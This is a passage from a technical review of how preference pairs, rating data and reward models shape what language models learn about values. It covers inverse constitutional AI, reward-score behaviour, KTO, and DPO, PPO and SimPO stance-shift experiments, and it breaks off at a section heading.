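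If the score for family duty is 6 for response A and 3 for response B, the sum is 9 whichever response the judge chose, so it can't explain the choice. The difference, chosen minus rejected, is 3 if the judge chose A and −3 if the judge chose B. Bhalla and colleagues use the sums to group pairs with similar subject matter, which helps to identify where a preference applies. Within each group, they test whether a feature appears more often on the chosen side than it does in the rest of the dataset.

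Their measure of difference is cruder than the example. It records only whether each feature passes a small threshold in one response but not the other, so two responses that both stress duty to different degrees could count as equal.

To test the method, Bhalla and colleagues predicted how an 8-billion-parameter model would change when trained on a public preference dataset called Dolci, then trained it and compared its responses before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. The researchers also correctly predicted that training would make the model more likely to comply with unsafe requests. A second version of the method, which grouped the pairs by prompt, accounted for 58%. The researchers expected a lower figure because many prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data. Subtracting one response's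 features from the other's within each pair can thus predict quite accurately what a model will learn from the pairs.

### Principles inferred from pairs and choices

The methods above look for differences before they consider which response won. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choices. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and have a language model judge responses by it. The inverse problem is to find a short constitution with which a language model can reproduce choices that people have already made. The procedure has five steps:

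- A language model reads a pair and the judge's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
- Software groups similar principles from all the pairs.
- It keeps one principle at random from each group.
- A language model applies each principle to each pair and votes for the first response, the second or neither.
- The researchers drop principles that rarely apply or often contradict the judges, and keep the best of the rest.

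A principle's vote is a comparative label, so the whole procedure depends on reading both responses together.

A model that reproduces people's choices with a constitution might make similar choices without it. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human judgments, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one, though the principles may have described the preferences correctly. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the worse response counted as chosen. They used half the pairs to find principles and the other half for testing. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 34% of the time without a constitution and 61% with one. Its own preferences could hardly explain this improvement, so the principles must have contained information about the labels.

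HH-RLHF is a harder case. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, changed the first step so that the language model proposes principles for groups of pairs with similar embedding differences, and made two smaller changes. Agreement with the original choices rose from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs whose responses had clearly different quality ratings, but barely changed on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, from 60.65% to 60.75%. An irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, reached 56.6% on the same harmlessness data, so the inferred principles added only about four points. Henneking and Beger attribute the difficulty to very subtle differences between the responses, and report that even people struggle to guess which one was chosen.

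Movva and colleagues compared their features with principles from the original procedure on five datasets, taking the top ten from each method for each dataset. With length held fixed, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Many of the principles were general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and they did not show that visitors to Chatbot Arena prefer unsafe responses or that Community Alignment annotators tend to reject mentions of sustainability. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found something the other had missed.

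A list of principles also may not specify what to do when they conflict. Suppose a judge is instructed to prefer responses that honour family obligations, protect the user's health and are short. Response A is better on the first principle, and response B is better on the other two. A majority vote would pick B, but a rule that follows whichever principle has been most accurate in the past might pick A. A language model given the list will pick one, but the list doesn't determine which.

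In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice between responses depends on the way principles are applied, using six language models on three datasets. They applied the same principles by majority vote and by giving the whole list to a language model as judge. The two methods picked the same response 73.4% of the time. They matched people's choices in 60.7% and 64.5% of cases, and two unrelated methods with those success rates would agree about 53% of the time. The principles therefore constrain the result, but in more than a quarter of the pairs the choice depended on how they were applied.

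The researchers then removed weak principles early and rewrote vague ones using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4%, and the majority vote became almost as accurate as the language model, at 64.6% compared with 65.5%. This suggests that the language model's own preferences had partly compensated for poor principles.

Even the individual votes depended on which model applied the principle. When two different models both marked a principle as relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% when one model repeated the task. A comparative label such as "A puts more weight on family duty" may therefore change if a different model assigns it, even though every model is given both responses.

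### Twenty-one categories of reasons

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a small set of reasons behind most choices. They took 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena, told GPT-4o which response the user had preferred, and asked for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 different labels. They had GPT-4o merge similar ones into 230 categories, then kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the pairs. The most common were clarity (48% of pairs), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

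They conclude that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people. But the 89% is the share of the 4,469 generated labels that fall into the categories, not the share of choices the categories could predict. "Clarity" might be a reasonable label for nearly half of all choices and still not help predict which of two responses a particular user will prefer.

As a check, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave 50 people 20 pairs each, told them which response the original user had preferred, and asked them to select likely reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, significantly more often than random reasons, and selected "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time, so the labels do describe something about the pairs. But these people, like GPT-4o, were explaining a stranger's choice after learning what it was. Their agreement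 shows that the reasons are plausible, though the original users might have given different ones.

None of the seven most common categories is a moral value. This is weak evidence that values seldom matter, because Chatbot Arena contains many technical questions and GPT-4o was instructed to give the most likely "stylistic" reasons. A judge who chose response A because they value family duty could easily be recorded as preferring clear and thorough answers.

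### Explanations that would fit either choice

A language model that knows which response was preferred can usually find a reason for the preference. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had nine models describe a user who would prefer the chosen response, then a user who would prefer the rejected one. GPT-4o read each description and guessed which response that user would like. For the best model, GPT-4o guessed correctly 91% of the time, and descriptions written for chosen responses did only about six points better than those written for rejected ones. On three of the four datasets, GPT-4o rated the two kinds of description as similar in quality.

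Balepur and colleagues wanted to help chatbots adapt to different users, so it was useful to them that rejected responses also suit some people. For an audit, the same result is a warning that a plausible explanation can be found for either choice. A model might attribute a choice of response A to the judge valuing family duty, and a choice of response B to the judge valuing independence. Both explanations describe the responses correctly, but they are not good evidence about a judge who in fact preferred the kinder tone.

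The problem is worse if the model must always give a reason. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o read a pair of responses and the judge's choice, then name one likely reason in each of five areas, including style, tone and harmlessness. GPT-4o would still give five reasons if the judge had picked at random. The researchers then train a classifier to predict the reasons from the prompt alone, so two people who sent the same care-home question would get the same predicted mix of reasons, even if one believed in family duty and the other in independence.

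People's explanations of their own decisions can be inaccurate too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the features that participants said had influenced their decisions with the features that best predicted those decisions. The participants who answered most consistently seemed to use very few features but said that more were relevant. A judge who mentions family duty, safety and kindness may have relied on only one of them.

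People's written feedback sometimes predicts their later ratings. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in their feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the request came from an earlier conversation, so the request cannot have been just an excuse for the ratings that followed.

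## Reward models as scorers of single texts

A language model can generate a reason for either choice, while a reward model outputs only a score. A reward model is trained on pairs but scores one response at a time, as the labellers in the audits of HH-RLHF did. It can therefore help show whether a labeller needs to see both responses to recover the contrast between them, or only needs to have learned from comparisons.

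### Scores fitted to differences

During training, developers adjust the model to reduce a number called the loss. For a prompt x with chosen response c and rejected response d, the usual loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d))

Here r is the model's score, and σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Suppose the judge chose A in the care-home pair. The loss is 0.47 if the model scores A at 5.5 and B at 5.0, and it is the same if the scores are −14.5 and −15.0. The loss falls to 0.05 if A scores three points higher than B and rises to 1.31 if A scores one point lower.

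Training a reward model on pairwise preferences corrects errors in the difference between the scores of A and B, but never checks either score by itself. People who label A and B separately get no such correction, so all their independent errors end up in the difference between their labels. A reward score is still a single-text label, because the model doesn't read B when it scores A. But the same model scores both responses on a fine scale, and it is trained to make the difference between the scores informative.

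A score means little on its own. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reports that its best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 to the responses in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. A response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. The scores can show that the model ranks A above B, but not that A is a good answer or a better one than an answer on another topic. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on people's ratings from 0 to 4. These models' scores stay close to the rating scale, so developers can use them to discard every response below a fixed standard.

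### Length, formatting and internal features

Length is the best-known influence on reward scores. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) summarise the early evidence in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Dubois and colleagues (2023) observed that language models tend to write longer responses after training against a reward model, and Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that reward scores correlate strongly with length.

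Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on how developers use the preferences. Before preference training, their language model's responses to a set of test questions averaged 1,729 characters. Training directly on the preference pairs shortened them to about 1,500. Two reinforcement learning methods that used the reward model lengthened them, to 1,843 and 2,200. Annotators had instructions to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so they probably did not want longer responses for their own sake. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text is meaningful, because the model with the longest responses also did best on a test that corrects for length.

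A reward model's preference for good formatting is harder to call an error, because annotators were told to reward it. The same instructions ranked formatting above clarity and below only correctness and following the user's request. But a researcher interested in values has the same problem whether or not the preference is a mistake. If response B has better headings than A, the gap between their scores reflects both the headings and what the responses say about family duty.

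Researchers can also look inside a reward model for the features that affect its scores. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose score is a sum over such features. They took the internal activity of a Llama 3 model halfway through its layers, at the last token of the response, and used a sparse autoencoder to split it into features. In the version with eight billion parameters, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any one response. The score is:

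r = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + w3·z3 + …

Each z is the strength of a feature in this response, and each w is a weight fitted to preference pairs. GPT-4o named the features by reading texts that activated them. Features that people tend to prefer include one for calculations and programming and one for ethical concerns such as privacy, respect and responsible communication. Other features respond to compliments, profanity or attempts to get around restrictions. The researchers could change how the model scored safety-related responses by adjusting a few weights, with little effect on the scores of other responses.

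Of these features, the one for ethical considerations is closest to a value, but judging by its description, it resembles a topic label. It could be equally active for a response that defends someone's privacy and for one that explains why privacy matters less than safety. If so, it would contribute equally to both scores and cancel out in the comparison. The weights are also the same for every prompt, so a feature for family duty could count for more in the care-home question than in a question about a neighbour's cat only if the question changed how active the feature was. This is possible because the model processes the question before the response.

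### Overlapping groups with separate centres

The reward models above start from language models that may already represent some of what people prefer. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, recorded the internal activity of ordinary language models as they processed chosen and rejected responses. The two groups mostly overlapped, but their centres were clearly separated, even in models without preference training. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the centres came together. The groups differed significantly along the direction in which activity varied most in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model family.

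Galatolo and Beloucif report standardised differences between the centres of 2.63 to 3.75, which they call very substantial. On a single scale, a difference of 2.63 standard deviations would let a simple cut-off classify about 90% of responses correctly. But their classifiers were right only about 60% of the time on HH-RLHF and a little over 75% on Nectar, another preference dataset. Small differences across the many dimensions of the models' activity probably add up to a large standardised difference. Classification accuracy is therefore a better guide to how well one can tell from a single response whether it won.

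The 60% figure isn't necessarily a failure, since HH-RLHF annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. The classifier also shows how comparisons can train a model to label single texts. It learned from individual responses marked "chosen" or "rejected", then labelled new pairs by scoring each response separately and picking the one with the higher score.

The researchers tried several ways of summarising the model's activity, including averaging it over the words of the response. When they included the words of the prompt in the average, they could no longer distinguish the chosen group from the rejected one. Both responses have the same prompt, so including it adds a large common part to both averages and makes the difference between them relatively small.

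Before instruction and preference training, the centres of chosen and rejected responses were distinct for PRISM's diverse participants, as they were for the standard datasets. After this training, the separation for PRISM was much weaker or absent. Galatolo and Beloucif infer that a model aligned to one set of preferences may be a poor judge of another. If so, a reward model built on an aligned model could miss a difference between duty and independence that the original model represented.

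### What happens when the question is missing

The quality of a response normally depends on the question. Xu and colleagues tested how much reward models use the question by deleting it and scoring the solution alone. They used mathematics problems and reward models trained on judgments of whether a solution was correct, rather than on preferences between two responses.

Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution. It also changed them less than replacing the question with a different one or altering its numbers, which had the largest effect on one set of school-level problems. The models can therefore score a solution without the question, but they use it when it is present, and their scores rise or fall if it conflicts with the solution.

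In a practical test, a reward model chose one of 16 solutions to each problem. Average accuracy on four sets of problems was 64.4% without a reward model, 66.5% with one that was given the question and 66.1% with one that wasn't. The small improvement from using a reward model was therefore about four fifths as large without the question. With only four solutions to choose from, it was half as large.

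A solution to a mathematics problem usually repeats the important numbers, so a reader can infer much of the question from the response. In the care-home pair, response A also mentions the mother, the years she looked after the user and the idea of moving in, so a reader could guess the question. A reward model might therefore score A and B almost as well without the prompt, but that wouldn't show that its judgment of family duty was independent of the topic.

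Swapping the question would be more informative than deleting it. A researcher could write two versions of a response, one with a reminder of what the user owes their family and one without, and score both after the care-home question and again after a question about building a website. If the reminder changes the score by the same amount in both places, the reward model has learned a general attitude to family duty. If the effect differs, it has learned something about when duty is relevant. The version without the reminder is needed because changing the question could shift the score by itself.

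Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to separate the two kinds of influence. They assume that a response is caused by the intention behind the prompt and by everything unrelated to the prompt, such as a habit of writing at length or flattering the user. They then train a decoder, a small model, to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. A better reconstruction is supposed to mean that the response follows the prompt's intention more closely. They train the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that it will learn what the four have in common.

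The researchers tested it on 300 preference pairs about helpfulness, mathematics and safety:

- They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each chosen response in a different style with the same facts. The decoder favoured the original 87.7% of the time.
- They also compared the chosen response with the rejected one. The decoder favoured the chosen response about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

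Lu and colleagues take the 50% as evidence that their measure adds something to human preferences instead of copying them, but we should also expect 50% if the measure captures what both responses share. Anyone could reconstruct the care-home question from either A or B. The prompt asks whether the mother should move in but doesn't determine the answer, so the recommendation is neither part of the prompt's intention nor an irrelevant habit. A decomposition with only these two causes can't properly account for a value signal that depends on the question.

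The measure can still improve a reward model. Lu and colleagues used it to give more weight in training to pairs where the chosen response fits the prompt better than the rejected one, and less weight to pairs where it fits worse. Their larger model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. They had to switch the adjustment off for some pairs, because a response that refuses a dangerous request can look off-topic next to one that complies. The same problem could affect values whenever the better answer questions the request.

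A more modest use of the decoder would be to check explanations based on relevance. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability may have lost because sustainability had little to do with the question. If the decoder reconstructed the prompt less well from those responses than from the responses they lost to, that would support the explanation.

### Comparing responses to different questions

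Preference datasets normally pair responses to the same prompt, but a reward model doesn't require it. Sun, Shen and Ton, in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that pairs from different prompts can even be better. Their argument starts from the assumption that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality:

P(correct choice) = σ(β × gap)

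The number β measures the annotator's ability. Suppose the scores of responses to one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β is also 1. The annotator then picks the better of two random responses 67.5% of the time. If β were 2, the annotator would pick the better one 77.8% of the time.

When the two responses answer different prompts, the gap also includes the difference between the prompts' average scores. If those averages vary as much as responses to a single prompt do, the typical gap grows by 41% and accuracy rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, annotators are on average at least as accurate with pairs from different prompts as with pairs from the same prompt.

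Their experiments support this. They generated responses with six language models to prompts from the two parts of HH-RLHF and simulated 40,000 choices for each reward model. They then measured how much each reward model improved the responses when it picked the best of 500. Reward models trained on pairs from different prompts generally did better. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Two responses drawn at random were about as close in quality as the deliberately similar ones, so ordinary preference datasets may often have this problem.

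The researchers simulated these choices by taking "true" scores from existing reward models and adding random errors. A simulated annotator applies one scale to every subject, but a person who compares advice about an ageing mother with advice about a printer may have no such scale.

Part of the larger gap comes from the difference between prompts, which a same-prompt pair removes. That difference contributes to the gain, but it also makes values harder to study. If annotators choose a response about a care home over one about a printer, they may simply find the subject more important. Pairs from different prompts can help a reward model learn general quality and link the separate scales of different prompts, but each such pair mixes the effects of topic and values.

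In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) showed each annotator two instructions, each with one response, and asked which response answered its own instruction better. In one example, a user asks why their dog is scratching, and the response suggests a bath. Another user asks for a chili recipe, and the assistant replies that it has no experience of cooking. Each response had already lost to another response to the same instruction. The annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

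People agreed with one another almost as often when comparing responses to different instructions as when comparing responses to the same one. Agreement was 68.8% on requests for help, compared with 70.1% for the same instruction, and 62% on summaries of online posts, compared with 69%. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, the annotators (people and ChatGPT) named a winner 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, they did not favour the earlier winner in 48% of cases, preferring the loser in 19% and calling a tie in most of the rest. A response can lose to an excellent rival and still be better than the winner of a weak pair, so we can't infer much about a response's absolute quality from the fact that it was "rejected".

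Bansal and colleagues then trained a language model on a mixture of ordinary and cross-instruction pairs. It beat the reference responses more often than a model trained with direct preference optimization on ordinary pairs alone, by 5.2 percentage points for summaries and 3.3 for requests for help. The mixture contained twice as many comparisons, but it still led by 4.2 points on summaries when the total was held equal. Training on cross-instruction pairs alone worked about as well. ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment measures ChatGPT's standards more than people's.

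The annotators were judging how well each response followed its own instruction. Two care-home responses with opposite values could do that equally well, and each would then win about as often against a response about a dog. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that very different instructions, such as how to cook fried rice and how to steal a neighbour's wifi, are hard to compare.

### Ratings and choices as training data

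If comparison is important when collecting labels, a reward model trained on choices should learn more than one trained on ratings of the same responses. HelpSteer2-Preference makes it possible to test this. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two responses. They rated each response's helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale, then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

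The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of annotators' preference. But the ratings missed some finer distinctions, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of data, starting from the same language model with 70 billion parameters:

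| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, without their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with their strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices with their strength | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then choices worked out from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Choices, with a model that reads both responses together | 90.0 |

Models trained on ratings and models trained on choices did about equally well when the choices recorded how strong each preference was. The two kinds of data also complemented each other. Adding real choices to a model trained on ratings raised its score by 0.7 points, but adding choices derived from the ratings did not help, presumably because they contained no new information.

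The difference was larger when the researchers skipped the reward model and trained a language model directly on the pairs. The model trained on real choices won 40.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for length, while the one trained on choices inferred from the ratings won 32.6%. On a harder test, they scored 52.8% and 47.7%, both below the 55.7% the model scored before this training. The ratings were therefore good for training a reward model but worse than real choices as a source of preference pairs.

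Annotators saw both responses, so their ratings were not strictly single-text labels. They may have compared the responses before rating either one, which would have helped the ratings match the choices. Ratings from annotators who saw only one response could well have matched less closely. The experiment therefore tests how a judgment is recorded more than how it is made.

The last row of the table shows a surprising result: a model that read both responses together scored lower than models that scored each one separately. Wang and colleagues suspect its task is harder because it must in effect score both responses and then compare the scores. They trained it on only about 6,600 examples, so more data could change the result. But the result doesn't support the idea that a labeller that has learned from comparisons still has to see both texts.

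RewardBench mostly tests quality, correctness and safety, and the annotators' written reasons were also rarely about values. By one model's count, 90% of the reasons mentioned qualities such as relevance, accuracy or good writing, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views or style. A scale that works for these qualities might work less well for family duty, where good annotators can disagree.

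### Training on approval of single responses

Chatbot users often click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after reading one response. If training on these clicks worked as well as training on preference pairs, comparing two responses would seem unnecessary. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method for such data, in which each response is marked only as desirable or undesirable. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

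As in direct preference optimization, each response has an implied reward. Here the reward, r, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since the start of training. The method compares r with a reference point, z. With the default settings, the loss is:

- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable response
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable response

Training therefore pushes desirable responses above the reference point, z, and undesirable ones below it. In principle, z is the average reward of all the responses the model might give, but Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. For instance, they might calculate how much more likely the model has become to answer the care-home question with advice about a printer. All the examples in a small batch share one estimate.

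KTO thus compares an answer with a reference point rather than with another answer to the same question. The researchers prove that if the reference point stays fixed, adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt changes the values KTO assigns but leaves every Bradley-Terry preference unchanged. The topic therefore no longer cancels out as it does in a preference pair.

The method nevertheless did well. Ethayarajh and colleagues took preference data, marked every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, and discarded the pairings. On a school mathematics test, a model trained this way scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% after direct preference optimization on the original pairs. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the scores were 52.6% and 44.1%. The two methods were nearly equal on tests of general knowledge and programming.

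The researchers also tried to rule out a benefit from the hidden pairs by keeping only one randomly chosen response per prompt. KTO's mathematics score fell to 50.0%, still well above the 40.0% for direct preference optimization. On a different dataset, KTO trained on single responses beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for direct preference optimization, while using 72% less data. The margin of error was almost four points either way, so this result shows only that the methods are comparable. In another experiment, KTO still outperformed direct preference optimization after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses.

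These tests show that training doesn't need both responses to a prompt. But every "desirable" label came from a judge's comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so the tests don't show that labels can come from people who saw only one response. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their way of converting pairs into single labels naive and suggest that a better one would improve the results.

Splitting pairs also keeps the labels balanced within each topic. Each prompt contributes one desirable and one undesirable response, so the topic can't predict the label. This remains true on average if researchers keep one response per prompt at random. Real approval clicks aren't balanced this way. Suppose 84% of users approve of care-home answer A when they see it alone and 76% approve of care-home answer B, while only 40% approve of typical answers about printers. A classifier trained on these clicks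 would mainly learn that care-home answers do well. KTO would mostly push A and B in the same direction, and what people think about family duty would appear only in the eight-point difference between them.

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that rely on the same balance. They split preference pairs, labeled each response a winner or a loser, and trained a model to predict the label from the response and its prompt, so each response's label still recorded the result of a comparison. The classifiers generally matched or beat Bradley-Terry reward models. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the simulated choices were wrong, but the classifiers handled higher error rates better.

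Later work on KTO mostly concerns how to set up the training. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that KTO and direct preference optimization lead to the same best model under certain conditions, including equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Split pairs meet this condition automatically, but approval clicks usually don't. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compares KTO with a variant that fixes the reference point at zero, again on split pairs. The clear winner varied by dataset. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends unpaired training to language models that don't write one word after another, and recommends KTO when feedback is limited or unbalanced.

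KTO may also treat unusual values as mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that an example has almost no influence on training once its implied reward is extremely high or low. This protects the model from wrong labels, but they warn that it can also prevent the model from learning from hard but important examples. If most judges favour family duty, KTO could discount the labels of the few who consistently mark such responses as undesirable.

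A fair test of single judgments would show some people only response A and others only response B, and ask whether they approve. A third group would choose between the two. Researchers could then train one model on the approvals and another on the choices, and compare how well each predicts new judges' choices on questions where values conflict. They should also train a model on the choices after splitting each one into separate labels for the chosen and rejected responses. If that model did well and the one trained on approvals did badly, the approval model's worse predictions would come from how people made the judgments, not from the format of the data.

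## Training experiments that vary how far the responses differ in values

Audits can show how paired responses differ, but a training experiment is needed to show what a model learns about values from the difference. Three recent studies trained language models on preference pairs, then measured the opinions the models expressed. Bhatia and colleagues compared ordinary pairs with pairs whose responses were written to disagree. Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed how the responses were produced. A third team kept both the prompts and the responses the same and changed only which response was chosen.

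### Ordinary pairs and their value gap

Bhatia and colleagues measured a model's stances with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion. The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. A rise in average support from 0.20 to 0.30 during training is a change of +0.10.

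Before any preference training, the researchers taught the models to follow instructions by having them imitate example answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, changed the models' stances a lot. In WildChat, 72% of the answers on these topics are neutral, and a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters became more neutral on immigration by 0.38 after training on WildChat. Nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of the training. The same model became more supportive by 0.15 after training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples in which 67% of the relevant answers are supportive.

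The researchers then trained the models on about 61,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by a language model. They used three algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model fitted to the pairs. The language model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
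- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, with the starting model as its reference.
- SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the comparison with the starting model. It trains the model to make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one by a set margin, after adjusting for length.

Stances mostly changed little. After DPO on UltraFeedback, for example, support for immigration had risen by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10.

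To find out why, Bhatia and colleagues selected the pairs that resembled their test questions and had GPT-4o label the stance of the chosen and rejected texts separately. They then measured the distance between the two texts' stance probabilities. This distance is zero if the probabilities are identical and 1.41 if one text certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. For most pairs in both datasets the distance was very small, which the researchers call a low value gap. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

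This audit compares labels within each pair, so it avoids the ambiguity that equal totals create in Value Imprint. But GPT-4o labelled whole conversations, including the user's message, and that shared text may have made some replies look more alike than they were.

### Pairs written to disagree

To create a larger value gap, Bhatia and colleagues took prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, answer each one twice. They told it to hold a strong view in favour of, say, immigration in one answer and against it in the other. This produced 9,453 pairs.

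GPT-4o also labelled each of these texts separately, and this time many pairs had a large gap. Directional labels on single texts can therefore detect a big enough difference in stance, so the small gaps in the ordinary datasets are unlikely to be just a failure of the labels. The test doesn't show whether the labels would detect a subtle difference, such as slightly more weight on family duty.

The researchers trained models on these pairs twice, first with the supporting response always chosen and then with the opposing one always chosen. These are the changes on immigration for the Llama model that had first imitated WildChat:

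| Algorithm | Chosen response | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Supports | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| DPO | Supports | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| SimPO | Supports | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| PPO | Opposes | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| DPO | Opposes | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | Opposes | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The paper's main text describes the 0.46 as a change in support, but its appendix shows that opposition rose by that amount. So reversing the labels reversed the direction in which DPO moved the model. Since the responses were the same in both runs, the labels must have caused the difference.

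Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards and moves it only part of the way towards one it doesn't. This conclusion fits immigration better than some other topics. On abortion, DPO raised opposition by 0.90 when the chosen response was opposed and support by 0.84 when it was supportive. The corresponding changes on the death penalty were 0.81 for opposition and only 0.30 for support.

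The family topic shows that a stance label can fail to show the direction of a change in values when its target is badly chosen. One set of responses favoured diverse and non-traditional families, and the other favoured traditional ones. But the labels recorded whether an answer supported "family and relationship values", which people on both sides would say they support. When the traditional responses were the chosen ones, DPO raised "support" by 0.18 and "oppose" by 0.20.

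### The algorithm and the starting model

PPO's weak effect depended on which dataset the model had imitated first. When the opposing response was chosen, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.05 over the 11 topics for the Llama model that had imitated WildChat, compared with 0.49 for DPO. For the Llama model that had imitated Alpaca, PPO raised it by 0.36 and DPO by only 0.27. The appendix lists identical changes for a Qwen model that also started from Alpaca, so one of the two tables was probably copied by mistake. Either way, a model that started from Alpaca changed a great deal under PPO.

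Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's weak effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. But the penalty alone doesn't obviously explain why the two starting points gave such different results. Another likely reason is that PPO learns only from responses the model writes itself. Most of WildChat's neutral answers are refusals, and a model that nearly always declines to take sides on immigration will seldom write an opposing answer for the reward model to score. DPO doesn't have this problem because the opposing answer is already in the data.

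The comparison between algorithms isn't entirely fair, either. The experiments used the recommended settings for each one, so the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The higher rate may account for some of DPO's larger effect.

### How much of the change the value gap explains

The next table compares how much support rose after training on UltraFeedback with how much it rose after training on the opposing pairs in which the supporting response was chosen. It assumes that both sets of figures come from the Llama model that started from WildChat, as the paper implies.

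| Algorithm | Topic | UltraFeedback | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Abortion | +0.07 | +0.84 |
| DPO | Immigration | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| DPO | Climate action | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| SimPO | Abortion | +0.11 | +0.43 |
| SimPO | Immigration | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| SimPO | Climate action | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| PPO | Abortion | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| PPO | Climate action | +0.20 | +0.05 |

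With DPO, the opposing pairs made a very large difference. With SimPO, they clearly mattered only on abortion, and with PPO, ordinary pairs changed the model more than opposing pairs did on all three topics. So the claim that ordinary pairs barely change stances is too strong for SimPO and PPO, at least on climate action.

Stances can evidently shift without a large value gap between the responses. On UltraFeedback, neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. If the chosen responses tend to be more forthcoming, a model that used to refuse may learn to answer, and so express whatever stance it already leaned towards. This would look like a change of values even though it came from a preference for helpfulness.

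The opposing pairs differ from UltraFeedback in other ways besides the gap. Each concerns one of the 11 test topics, one model wrote all the responses, and the labels always favour the same side. Separating the effect of the gap from these differences requires an experiment that holds the prompts constant.

### Candidates that are too alike

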